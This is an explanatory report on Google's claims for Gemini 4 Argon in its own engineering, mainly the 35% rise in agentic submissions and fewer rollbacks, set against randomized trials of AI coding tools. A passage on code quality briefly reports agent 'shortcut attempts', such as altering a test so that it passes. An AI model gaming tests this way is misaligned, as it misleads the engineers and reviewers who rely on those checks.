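# How Google uses Gemini 4 Argon in its own engineering and science

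## What Google reported, and how code is changed at Google

Gemini 4 Argon is a large AI model from Google and the first in its Gemini 4 family. It takes in text, images and video, and Google intends it for long jobs with many steps, such as repairing a big program or working through a stack of financial documents. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" that was "rolling out soon".

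For the next two weeks, few people outside Google could use it. Huang (黄, 2026), in *Gemini 4能追回多少？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, writes that Google first gave access to a small group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before their release. On 13 October, Google released the model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a leadership shakeup at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

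Google's October claims describe work with Argon, a model Google surpassed within weeks. Developers had another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, by 17 November, when *See what 5 builders are making with Gemini 4 Carbon* (Fusaro, 2026) presented some of their projects. Google DeepMind reports scores of 61.2% for Carbon and 55.0% for Argon on the software engineering test FrontierSWE 2. By 2 December, *See what 14 builders are making with Gemini 4 models* (Schneider, 2026) also covered two more models, Hydrogen and Neon.

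### Coding agents and Antigravity

A coding agent is an AI model with tools for reading files, editing code and running programs and tests. It works in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the software around it, which programmers call the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, such as an error message. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop continues until it finishes the task or gives up. With a chatbot that only writes code on request, the user has to paste in the code, run it and find out whether it works.

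Long jobs need a high output limit, and Argon can produce up to a million tokens, or word fragments, in a single output. Huang compares this with 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 64,000 for the previous generation of Gemini.

Antigravity is the name of both Google's harness and a set of products Google has built on it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick lists a code editor, a web version in which agents do most of the work, a command-line tool, and a kit for programmers who want to build on Antigravity. He says the same harness powers Google's other products. In its announcement of Antigravity 2.0, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Google recommends running it beside whatever editor a programmer likes and says its own staff were already doing so.

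Google also sells Antigravity, and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan could use Argon in it from 13 October. Outsiders can therefore try the same model in the same product line, but not on Google's private code, where many of the reported gains arose.

### The path of a code change

Google keeps most of its code in one shared code base, Google3. Ranganathan and Dobson (2025) describe a project to make Google's programs run on a second kind of processor. In a December 2026 update, they reported that the work had so far covered roughly 60,000 packages, across billions of lines of code. Sharing code on this scale saves a lot of duplicate work, but many programs can then depend on one small library, and a careless edit to it can break a product whose engineers have never heard of the library.

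Every change therefore passes through several checks. Take an invented case, a program that needs five seconds to start.

1. An engineer, or an agent working for one, looks for the cause with a profiler, a tool that shows where a running program spends its time or memory. Suppose the program spends three of the five seconds loading a table that it seldom uses. The author edits the code so that the table loads only when something asks for it.
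2. Automated tests run on the changed program and on other programs that depend on it. Many of these are regression tests: a regression test fails if a later change breaks something that used to work. One of them might look up an entry in the table and compare the answer with the right one. A careful author adds another, which fails if start-up ever becomes slow again.
3. A reviewer, who must be someone other than the author, reads the change. This is code review. The reviewer asks whether the change does what its description promises and whether the tests cover it, and can approve it, ask for revisions or refuse it.
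4. After approval, the change enters the shared code base. It is now a submission. An agentic submission is, roughly, one that a coding agent wrote wholly or largely.
5. If the change then causes trouble, engineers can remove it again, which is a rollback. In the invented case, the first user to need the table might now wait three seconds at a busy moment. A rollback brings the old behavior back at once, and the author can look for a better fix without hurry.

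None of these checks is complete. A test catches only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. Reviewers have limited time, and an agent can give them a lot to read. A rollback happens only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to the change, so a low number of rollbacks can mean that the code is good or that nobody has noticed its faults yet. A change that the reviewer refuses in the third step never becomes a submission, so a count of submissions leaves out the time the agent and the reviewer spent on it.

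The checks are weakest for legacy code, meaning old code that is still in use and hard to change safely. The engineers who wrote it may have left, it may have few tests, and other programs may rely on its oddities. Before changing it, an engineer often has to write tests that record its current behavior, even where that behavior looks like a mistake.

Google was using agents for such large changes before Argon existed. In May, Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) wrote in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* that coding agents excel at "localized, self-contained tasks" but that changes across a whole code base demand more. They reported that AI help made it six times faster to move AI models from TensorFlow to JAX, two of Google's machine learning libraries. Some of the results Google claimed for Argon in October may therefore come from methods and tools its teams had developed with earlier models.

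Some of Google's software is also kept outside Google3. Chromium, the code base that the Chrome browser is built on, and the Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, are both public. Outsiders can read changes to them as they arrive.

### What Google claimed

Most of the claims below come second-hand from *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), the news site Newsroom America's summary of Google's October launch post. Two come from Huang's account of what Google said in September. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026), by two engineers and a marketer at Google Cloud, is a first-hand source on the ADK. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, repeated the claim about rollbacks in an interview summarized in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026).

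| Task | Number given | Who reported it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday work of Google's engineers with Argon in Antigravity | Agentic submissions up more than 35%, rollbacks down by nearly a third | Google's launch post, second-hand; Pichai on rollbacks, through Dominguez | No underlying data |
| Speeding up the ADK | About 40% less time to prepare long sessions in memory; first-time loading 21% faster | Weale and colleagues, first-hand | Code, prompts and review decisions |
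| Separating Chromium's core webpage handling from a legacy folder of about 6 million lines | "Months" of work in weeks | Google's launch post, second-hand | Chromium's code |
| Replacing 32,000 lines of processor-specific code in libgav1, a video decoder | 2.7 times as fast as an earlier version in the language Rust | Google in September, through Huang | The decoder is open source |
| Improving an algorithm for the quantum computing team | 40% better than a public baseline, within minutes | Google in September, through Huang | The baseline |
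| Speeding up xTB, a quantum chemistry package | 2.3 times as fast | Google's launch post, second-hand | xTB is open source |
| Running Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on the vLLM software | 2.85 times as fast from end to end | Google's launch post, second-hand | vLLM is open source, and Gemma is an open model |
| Rewriting AlphaQubit, an AI system that helps correct errors in quantum computers, as one optimized program for its chip | Throughput nearly doubled | Google's launch post, second-hand | Nothing named; the version is internal |
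| Finding counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, which concerns the confinement of hot plasma for fusion | None | Google's launch post, second-hand | Google offers the examples as benchmarks for fusion researchers |
| Designing serine esterases, a class of enzymes | Five new designs active in the laboratory | Google's launch post, second-hand | No paper named |
| Teaching a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a bag-tossing game, from a video | Seven successful shots in a row | Google's launch post, second-hand | No data named |
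| Tuning YouTube's comment servers; reviewing the drone simulator of Wing, Google's sister company | None in the summary | Google; missing from the summary | Nothing named |
| Modernizing old scientific programs in the language Fortran | None in the summary | Google; missing from the summary | Varies by program |

The YouTube, Wing and Fortran examples are the hardest to trace. Neither the Newsroom America summary nor Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page, as of 5 December, includes them. The showcase on the Gemini 4 page consists of customer praise.

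Some gains also look larger than others because the figures use different scales. A program that runs 2.3 times as fast takes about 43% of its former time, a cut of 57%. A 40% cut in time makes a step about 1.7 times as fast. Either gain could be in a step that takes up very little of the whole job, in which case users would hardly notice it.

Each ratio also depends on its baseline. The libgav1 comparison is with an earlier Rust version of the decoder, so it doesn't show whether the new version beats the original that the Rust code was meant to replace. Weale and colleagues limit their 40% figure to long sessions, but *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* omits that condition. Someone who read only the summary would expect a gain in short sessions that the engineers did not report.

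### Why a launch post shows successes

A launch post is an advertisement, and its examples are the ones that went well. Huang says thousands of Google employees were already using Argon for their tasks at the end of September, but Google lists only about a dozen projects. Nobody outside the company knows how many other projects failed, brought a gain too small to mention, or would have gone just as well with an older model. Even if only one attempt in a hundred turned out spectacularly, thousands of users would produce enough examples for a post. Selection probably inflates the numbers too, because a measured speedup is partly luck and a company picking its best results will tend to pick lucky ones. Similarly, the summary mentions the robot's seven shots in a row but not how many it missed before or after. The cases are still useful evidence if Google describes them accurately, because each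 one shows that Argon can do such a thing at least once under some conditions. But they don't show how often an ordinary engineer should expect the same. Weale and colleagues come closest to an exception, because they report four optimizations that they rejected alongside the two that they shipped. They also remark that most launch demos tell a working engineer "very little about how the model handles an existing codebase".

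Bloomberg, according to Huang, reported that Argon's performance dropped when people used it for real work, despite its strong benchmark scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of that research are becoming automatic. This finding covers only AI research, which is a small part of what Google's engineers do. It is also compatible with a large rise in submissions, because writing code faster does little for a project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments or decisions. Still, it is much more modest than the statement in Google's launch post from the same month.

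How well outsiders can check Google's claims depends on the kind of evidence behind them. The 35% figure covers the whole company rather than a few favorite projects, but only Google can compute it, and Google chose which count to publish. According to Dominguez, Pichai now calls an older measure, the share of code that AI writes, "meaningless". Outside researchers have run controlled experiments in which only some programmers get an AI tool. These can separate the tool's effect from other changes at the time, but they mostly cover tools older than Argon. Where the code is open, anyone with a suitable computer can time the versions from before and after a change. YouTube's servers and Wing's simulator are private, so readers have little beyond Google's word for claims about them. The scientific results are easier to test once the details are public. A mathematician can check a counterexample,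 and a laboratory can make an enzyme and measure its activity, without knowing how much of the work Argon did.

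## The reported rise of over 35% in code submissions

Google's broadest claim about Argon concerns everyday programming. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, agentic submissions rose by more than 35% among Google software engineers who used Argon in Antigravity, while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. As worded, the 35% figure covers only agentic submissions by engineers who used Argon, not the total output of Google's engineers.

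The summary gives no baseline, time period, number of engineers or comparison group. It also doesn't define an agentic submission, so a change that an agent drafted and an engineer then half rewrote may or may not count. Google's own wording may be narrower, since the same summary left out that the ADK figure applies only to long sessions.

The thousands of early users Huang mentions may include people who aren't engineers and people who tried the model only once. Google published the figure on 13 October, less than two weeks after announcing the model, so the data probably cover a few weeks or months of internal use.

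Google also had a reason to publish a number from real work at the time. On 1 October, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered the company's response to a report that the model did worse in practice than on benchmarks. Google could answer that criticism better with a count of accepted code changes than with another benchmark score.

### From agentic submissions to all submissions

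The effect on Google's total submissions depends on what share of them were agentic before the rise. To use invented numbers, suppose a group of engineers makes 1,000 submissions a week and agents write 500 of them. A 35% rise brings the agentic submissions to 675. If the other 500 stay level, the total rises by 17.5%, to 1,175.

If non-agentic submissions stay level, the total rises by 35% times the share of submissions that were agentic at the start. The total would rise by 3.5% if that share was 10%, and by 28% if it was 80%. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, but that figure can't be used as the starting share because it measures the amount of code, not the number of submissions.

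Non-agentic submissions may not stay level, though. When an engineer gives an agent a job that she would otherwise have done by hand, the submission counts as agentic instead, and the total doesn't change. If this explained all 175 extra agentic submissions in the example, agentic submissions would still be up 35%, but the group would still make 1,000 submissions a week. The engineers might have saved a lot of time, but the total wouldn't show it. Engineers could also use the hours that agents free up to write more code themselves, which would raise non-agentic submissions too. The summary doesn't include a figure for all submissions, which would show which of these happened.

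### What Google may have compared

The meaning of the 35% figure depends on what Google compared. Google may have compared engineers' output with Argon to the same engineers' output with an older Gemini model in Antigravity. If so, the figure measures progress from one model to the next and depends partly on how good the older model was. That model was probably not very good. Huang cites a Bloomberg report from July that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that Google was still working on coding, its biggest weakness. Google then skipped 3.5 Pro and released Argon instead. Engineers elsewhere who switch to Argon from a strong rival model shouldn't then expect the same gain.

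If these engineers worked without Antigravity in the earlier period, the 35% rise would include the harness's effect as well as the model's.

A comparison with an earlier period also picks up other changes, and agents were spreading through Google well before Argon. By the company's own figures, AI's share of new code rose from 50% in the fall of 2025 to 75% in April 2026. If the total amount of new code stayed level, AI-written code grew by half in roughly six months without Argon. Submissions may not have grown at the same pace as code, but a 35% rise in agentic submissions over half a year would look like the earlier trend continuing or even slowing, while the same rise within two weeks would be a sharp jump. The claim doesn't state the period, which is perhaps its most important omission.

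Comparing Argon users with non-users over the same weeks would remove the trend, but the engineers who try a new model first are probably the ones who already used agents the most. Suppose that before anyone had Argon, enthusiasts made 27 agentic submissions a month and their colleagues made 20 (again, invented numbers). If the enthusiasts adopt Argon and nothing else changes, Argon users will be 35% ahead of non-users even though the model has contributed nothing. Following the same engineers over time only partly avoids this problem, because an engineer may start using a new agent just when a large batch of suitable work arrives. Randomized trials deal with both the trend and the differences between engineers by assigning the tool at random.

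Outsiders can no longer try even a rough version of the comparison in Antigravity, because Google has stopped offering customers the way of working that its figure describes. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reports in *谷歌Antigravity转向多模型协作* that Google withdrew Argon from the product on 30 November, 48 days after the release, to concentrate computing power on newer models. Google now splits the work there among Neon for everyday programming, Carbon for hard reasoning and checking, and Hydrogen for fast execution. Google says that in its own tests the new arrangement finished tasks 19% faster and used 24% less of a user's allowance.

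### What a count of submissions can show

Submissions vary widely in size. One may correct a misspelled comment while another replaces the way a product stores its data, and each adds one to the count. The count would therefore rise if agents made small repairs easy enough that engineers did the ones they had been putting off. Those repairs could well be worth having, but 35% more submissions would then mean much less than 35% more value.

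Agents may also split the same work into more, smaller submissions. If an engineer used to submit a 600-line change in one piece and an agent submits it as six 100-line changes, the count rises sixfold but the program is the same. Google's public guide to code review recommends small changes because reviewers can check them faster and more thoroughly, and because they are easier to roll back. An agent that follows the guide better than a busy human does would therefore improve the process while inflating the count.

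If each of the 175 extra submissions in the earlier example takes 20 minutes to review, reviewers spend another 58 hours a week reading code. Rejected changes take review time too. If reviewers accepted only one proposal in three, as Weale and colleagues did with Argon's optimizations of the ADK, the 175 extra submissions would require 525 reviews, or 175 hours, though routine changes are probably accepted more often. Whether the extra review time is worthwhile depends on how long engineers would have needed to write the code themselves, which a submission count doesn't measure.

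Still, a submission is a better unit than a line of generated code. It has passed automated tests and been approved by a reviewer, so an agent can't raise the count just by producing a lot of text. If Argon's changes had been mostly useless, reviewers would presumably have rejected many of them or stopped reading them. A rise of more than 35% in accepted changes is decent evidence that Google's engineers found more jobs they were willing to hand to an agent, but weak evidence of how much more they got done.

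### What the rollback figure adds

A rise in submissions would be a poor result if breakage rose too, so the summary also gives a figure for rollbacks. Its phrase "reducing code rollbacks by nearly a third" could refer to the total number of rollbacks or to the number per submission. The table shows both, using an invented starting point of 10,000 submissions and 100 rollbacks and rounding "nearly a third" up to a third.

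| | Before | After, if the rate falls by a third | After, if the number falls by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Rollbacks | 100 | 90 | About 67 |
| Rollbacks per 100 submissions | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

For every 100 rollbacks Google's engineers used to deal with, they would now deal with 90 if the rate fell by a third, or about 67 if the number did. In the second case, the chance that any one submission is rolled back falls by about half. The literal wording favors the number, but people often say "fewer rollbacks" when they mean a lower rate.

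The difference between the rate and the number of rollbacks matters even more if the mix of submissions changes. Suppose the extra 3,500 submissions are all trivial edits that are never rolled back, and nothing else changes. There are still 100 rollbacks, but now out of 13,500 submissions, so the rate falls from 1% to 0.74%. That is a 26% drop with no improvement in the risky code. Splitting large changes into small ones has a similar effect, because if one piece out of six is faulty, there is one rollback in six submissions instead of one in one. Easy or smaller changes could therefore account for most of the reported improvement if Google means the rate, but not if it means the number, because adding harmless submissions doesn't remove any rollbacks.

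It is also unclear whether Google counted rollbacks of agentic submissions only or of everything these engineers submitted. A drop across everything would be more impressive, but it could have causes unrelated to agents, such as better tests.

Argon's newness also makes its rollbacks hard to compare with those of older code, because some faults take a long time to surface. Suppose 60% of rollbacks happen within two weeks of submission. If Google counted Argon's rollbacks after two weeks and compared them with a complete count for older code, Argon would appear to have 40% fewer rollbacks even if the code were equally good. Google could avoid this by counting rollbacks over the same period for both groups, such as the first 14 days after submission. Its engineers surely know this, but the summary doesn't say whether they did it.

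Many faults never lead to a rollback. A change can make a program harder to understand or open a security hole that nobody finds for a year. Engineers can also leave a faulty change in place and submit a repair on top of it, which is more attractive now that agents can often write the repair in minutes. A fault that used to produce a rollback might now produce an extra agentic submission, which would improve both of Google's figures.

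There is some reason to think the quality of the changes improved. Google reports that Argon's shortcut attempts dropped to 2% on coding benchmarks. A shortcut is a way to get credit for a task without doing it, such as altering a test so that it passes. An agent that does this less often should cause fewer problems after approval. The two figures are more convincing together, because rollbacks should have gone up if agents had been getting a lot of bad code past tired reviewers, at least for faults that show up quickly.

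### Google's earlier numbers on AI-written code

Before October 2026, Google usually described its use of AI in programming by the share of new code that AI wrote, though the wording changed several times.

| Date | Figure | What it describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than a quarter | New code that AI generated and engineers reviewed and accepted | Pichai, on an earnings call |
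| April 2025 | Well over 30% | Code entering the code base that involved people accepting AI suggestions | Pichai, on an earnings call |
| Fall 2025 | 50% | New code generated by AI | Pichai, looking back in April 2026 |
| February 2026 | About 50% | Code that coding agents wrote and engineers reviewed | Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer, on an earnings call |
| April 2026 | 75% | New code generated by AI, subject to engineers' approval | Pichai, in a statement |
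| October 2026 | Up more than 35% | Agentic submissions by engineers using Argon in Antigravity | Google's launch post, second-hand |

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports the figures for both the fall of 2025 and April 2026. It describes them the same way, so the rise from 50% to 75% is probably the most reliable comparison in the series. The older figures are harder to compare with these. In 2024 the main tool was autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. By February 2026 Ashkenazi was talking about agents that write whole changes, so "AI wrote this code" describes a very different division of labor in the two cases.

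Even for a single piece of code, the share written by AI depends on how it is counted. Suppose an engineer types 40 lines of a 100-line change, accepts the other 60 from an AI tool, and then rewrites 30 of those 60. The AI share is 60% if we count all the lines the engineer accepted, 30% if we count only those left unchanged, and 100% if we count the whole of any change that involved AI suggestions.

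Two figures from Google in 2024 are an example of how much the method of counting matters. In June, Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote on Google's research blog that 50% of code characters were completed with AI help. Their total included only characters accepted from AI suggestions and characters typed by hand, so it left out pasted code. Four months later, Pichai put the share at "more than a quarter" of all new code. AI use at Google surely hadn't halved in that time, so the difference almost certainly comes from how the code was counted.

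Comparisons with other companies have the same problem. EconoTimes compares Google's 75% with a survey of 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers, run by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Those estimates are guesses about a looser category in a different year, so they can't show how far ahead Google is.

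*Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai had given up on measuring the share of code written by AI, and that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead. Pichai has a point. A share can't exceed 100%, so from 75% it could grow by at most a third, however much the agents improved. It also rises when agents write longer code than necessary, and it doesn't reflect problems they solve by deleting code. Counts of submissions and rollbacks have no such ceiling and are somewhat closer to what a company wants from its engineers. But Google can't continue the old series with the new measures, because a percentage increase in agentic submissions can't be converted into a share of code.

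Google has used a measure closer to productivity before. In June 2025, Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the company's most important metric was how much AI had increased its engineering velocity, or the overall speed at which its engineers work. He put the gain at 10%, when AI was involved in more than 30% of new code. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the ratio between the two numbers has probably changed. But it would be surprising if a 35% rise in agentic submissions meant that the same engineers got 35% more done.

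## Controlled experiments on AI coding tools

Google's 35% figure combines Argon's effect with differences between the people who chose to use it and those who didn't. A randomized trial separates the two. Researchers assign the tool at random, so the groups with and without it differ only by chance in skill, enthusiasm, current work and anything else nobody thought to measure. Other changes during the trial, such as better tests across the company, affect both groups and so don't account for a difference between them.

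Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) includes both an observational comparison and a randomized trial. Social scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. For the trial, Anthropic recruited researchers who hadn't adopted one and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to its agent, Claude Code. Six months later, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and some of the control group used AI anyway (25% used it for cleaning data, against 34% of those with free access), so the trial probably understates the agent's effect for someone who actually uses it. Still, anyone who looked only at the voluntary adopters would have expected more papers than the trial found.

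### Google's trial in 2024

Google has run a randomized trial on its own engineers, though with much older tools. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, recruited 96 full-time Google engineers and asked each of them to extend the same unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines so that an invented product could log its messages in Google's storage system. The task counted as done when all the tests passed.

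Half of the engineers had three AI features switched on. One completed code as they typed, another adapted pasted code to fit the surrounding code, and the third edited code in response to plain English requests. None was an agent, so the engineers still had to run the tests and find the errors themselves.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between them, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 40% less time to 3% more. The tools probably helped, but 96 people were too few to tell by how much, because individual times ranged from about four minutes to four and a half hours. Paradis and colleagues also note that they were evaluating their own team's tools.

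A larger set of trials measured ordinary work instead of an assigned job. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, pooled three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to an AI code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 6% to 46%. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a 2026 review by Thomas, who leads a software team, adds that only Microsoft's result was clearly larger than its uncertainty. The trials counted each pull request as a task. A pull request is roughly what Google calls a submission, so these trials come closest to Google's way of counting.

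### METR's trials in 2025 and 2026

The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It covered 246 real tasks by 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed their tasks in advance, including bug fixes and new features, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

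Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects were also hard for AI, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code and many unwritten conventions that experienced contributors know.

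METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust these estimates much and thinks the real savings were probably larger.

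The design broke down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose all tasks are equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for one in four and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 12.5% of the total time, but if developers hold back exactly the tasks where it helps, the trial will show no saving. One developer also finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

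*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives some idea of how much METR's overall estimate of 6% could understate the speedup. The reanalysis gets 20% under assumptions that deliberately favor high speedups.

METR is now considering running shorter experiments, paying developers more, using set tasks, and assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout. The last option would make it harder for developers to hold back particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants because developers differ a lot.

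### Trials with coding agents

The largest trial of 2026 took place in August at an Indian IT services company. According to the registration for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led team randomized 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. Some had no AI, some had GitHub Copilot with a small Claude model, and some had Copilot with stronger Claude models as well. They spent a day adding features to an application whose code had never been online, and hidden tests scored their work. The registration doesn't specify whether participants could use Copilot as an agent, and the team has not yet posted results. The trial may underestimate the effect of AI because the researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt.

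The other trials with agents are much smaller. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarizes one in which 20 experienced Copilot users did some tasks with Copilot and others with the agent OpenHands. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. All Hands AI, one of the two institutions behind the study, makes OpenHands.

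In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students program a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent were faster and more accurate, but they did much worse on questions about their own code and lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the game without the agent. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, likewise found that AI lowered comprehension scores, except among people who used it to get explanations. At Google, this matters most for the person who has to repair an agent's submission a year later.

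### Why the results differ

Some trials measured time and others measured output. The table converts the main results to output, assuming that people do one task at a time. For example, 21% less time per task means 27% more tasks per hour.

| Trial | Tool | Code | Change in tasks finished per hour or week | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion | Developers' everyday work | +26% | +6% to +46% |
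| Paradis and colleagues | Completion, pasting and prompts, 2024 | Unfamiliar | +27% | −3% to +67% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Very familiar | −16% | −28% to −2% |
| METR, returning developers | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | Their own projects | +22% | −8% to +61% |
| METR, new developers | The same | Their own projects | +4% | −8% to +18% |

Familiarity with the code probably helps explain the gap between the results of Cui and colleagues and those of Becker and colleagues. Becker and colleagues found that their developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew better. The Google engineers in 2024 were working on code they had never seen, so AI could save them some reading. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two studies' intervals don't overlap. The age of the tools doesn't explain it either, since the developers who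 slowed down had the newer ones. Better tools may explain why the ten returning developers seem to have gone from being slower with AI to being faster within a year, though those two intervals do overlap.

The benefit of an agent also depends on the task. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, watched four programmers of industrial robots work with and without an agent. The agent made them more productive only when the code was highly repetitive. Four people are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the common experience that agents do well on tedious, easily specified work.

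Measuring time can also give a different answer from measuring output. An engineer who works on another job while an agent runs may spend as long as before on each task and still finish more in a week. Counting output captures that gain, but the count also rises when AI leads people to write more code for the same job. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers with AI took longer to finish their tasks but wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, so a count of lines would have shown a large gain.

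### What developers believed

The 16 developers in that trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased their time by 19%. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long, so their mistake was mostly in judging AI's effect. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Thomas describes a three-week study of 106 developers that found a similar gap. Measured activity didn't change, but 84% reported positive changes in their daily work.

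One possible reason is that people may mistake easier work for faster work, since some of METR's developers reported that working with AI took less effort. Newer agents have raised the estimates further. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who know about the earlier mistakes, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work. Google's count of submissions has many problems, but it doesn't depend on engineers' estimates of their own speed.

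### What carries over to Argon

Nobody has published a randomized trial of Argon, and the percentages measured for older tools are a poor guide to its effect. The 19% slowdown is weak evidence that Argon slows anyone down, because developers mostly had to clean up the code that the tools in that study produced. Google's 2024 trial studied the company's own engineers working in its own code base, but it tested features that helped them type code, while Argon can carry out a whole change.

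The findings about people and organizations should carry over better. Engineers who choose a new tool will still differ from those who don't, they will probably still misjudge their own speed, and review will still take time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the finished software. Because the companies chose when to adopt, this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it covers far more ordinary work.

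A better model may not bring more finished work, either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied developers who had to fall back on weaker models when a US export control directive cut all customers off from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. It compared how often their proposed changes were accepted before, during and after the interruption with the acceptance rate for developers who had never used Fable 5. It also followed eight ordinary model upgrades. The study found that higher-scoring models did not lead to more completed work, which is a reason to doubt that switching from an older Gemini model to Argon would by itself produce 35% more useful work.

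### A trial that would test Google's figure

Google could test its figure by randomly assigning whole teams, which would work better than assigning single engineers because teammates review each other's code and copy each other's methods. Half the teams would get Argon in Antigravity, and the rest would keep the previous Gemini model in the same harness. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the model. Nobody would have to give up agents, so Google would largely avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. Adding a third group without agents would let Google measure the combined effect of Antigravity and the model, but it would probably bring the refusals back.

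Before learning its assignment, each team would list the work it planned for the next six months. The main outcome would be how much of that list the team finished, as judged by people who didn't know which model it had. Agents can't improve this number by splitting changes or adding trivial ones. Google would also count:

- all submissions, agentic and otherwise, under one fixed definition
- hours that engineers spent writing, prompting and reviewing, including on changes that reviewers refused
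- rollbacks and follow-up repairs within 90 days of each submission, for both groups
- how well engineers could explain or extend the code several months later

Google would have to analyze every team in its assigned group, including teams that hardly used Argon. If it dropped those teams, it would again be comparing enthusiasts with everyone else.

The trial would need to be large. Cui and colleagues had 4,867 developers and still couldn't distinguish a gain of 10% from one of 40%. With equally noisy data, halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many developers, or nearly 20,000. Google could use fewer by adjusting for each team's earlier output. It has tens of thousands of engineers and decides which models they get, so it could run the trial during the rollout of its next model by randomly choosing which teams get early access. If those teams made 35% more agentic submissions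 but finished only 5% more of their planned work, Google would know that most of the extra submissions had replaced other work or added little to it.

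## An overnight run on open-source code

Google's most detailed account of Argon at work covers one job, speeding up the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's public framework for building agents. Weale and colleagues give enough detail to follow Argon's work from the first prompt to the final code review, though their account can't replace a randomized trial.

The Python version of ADK has about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files, and 16,892 unit tests, which each check one small piece of the program. That is about one test for every 12 lines, so a careless change is quite likely to make a test fail. This makes ADK well suited to an agent working alone.

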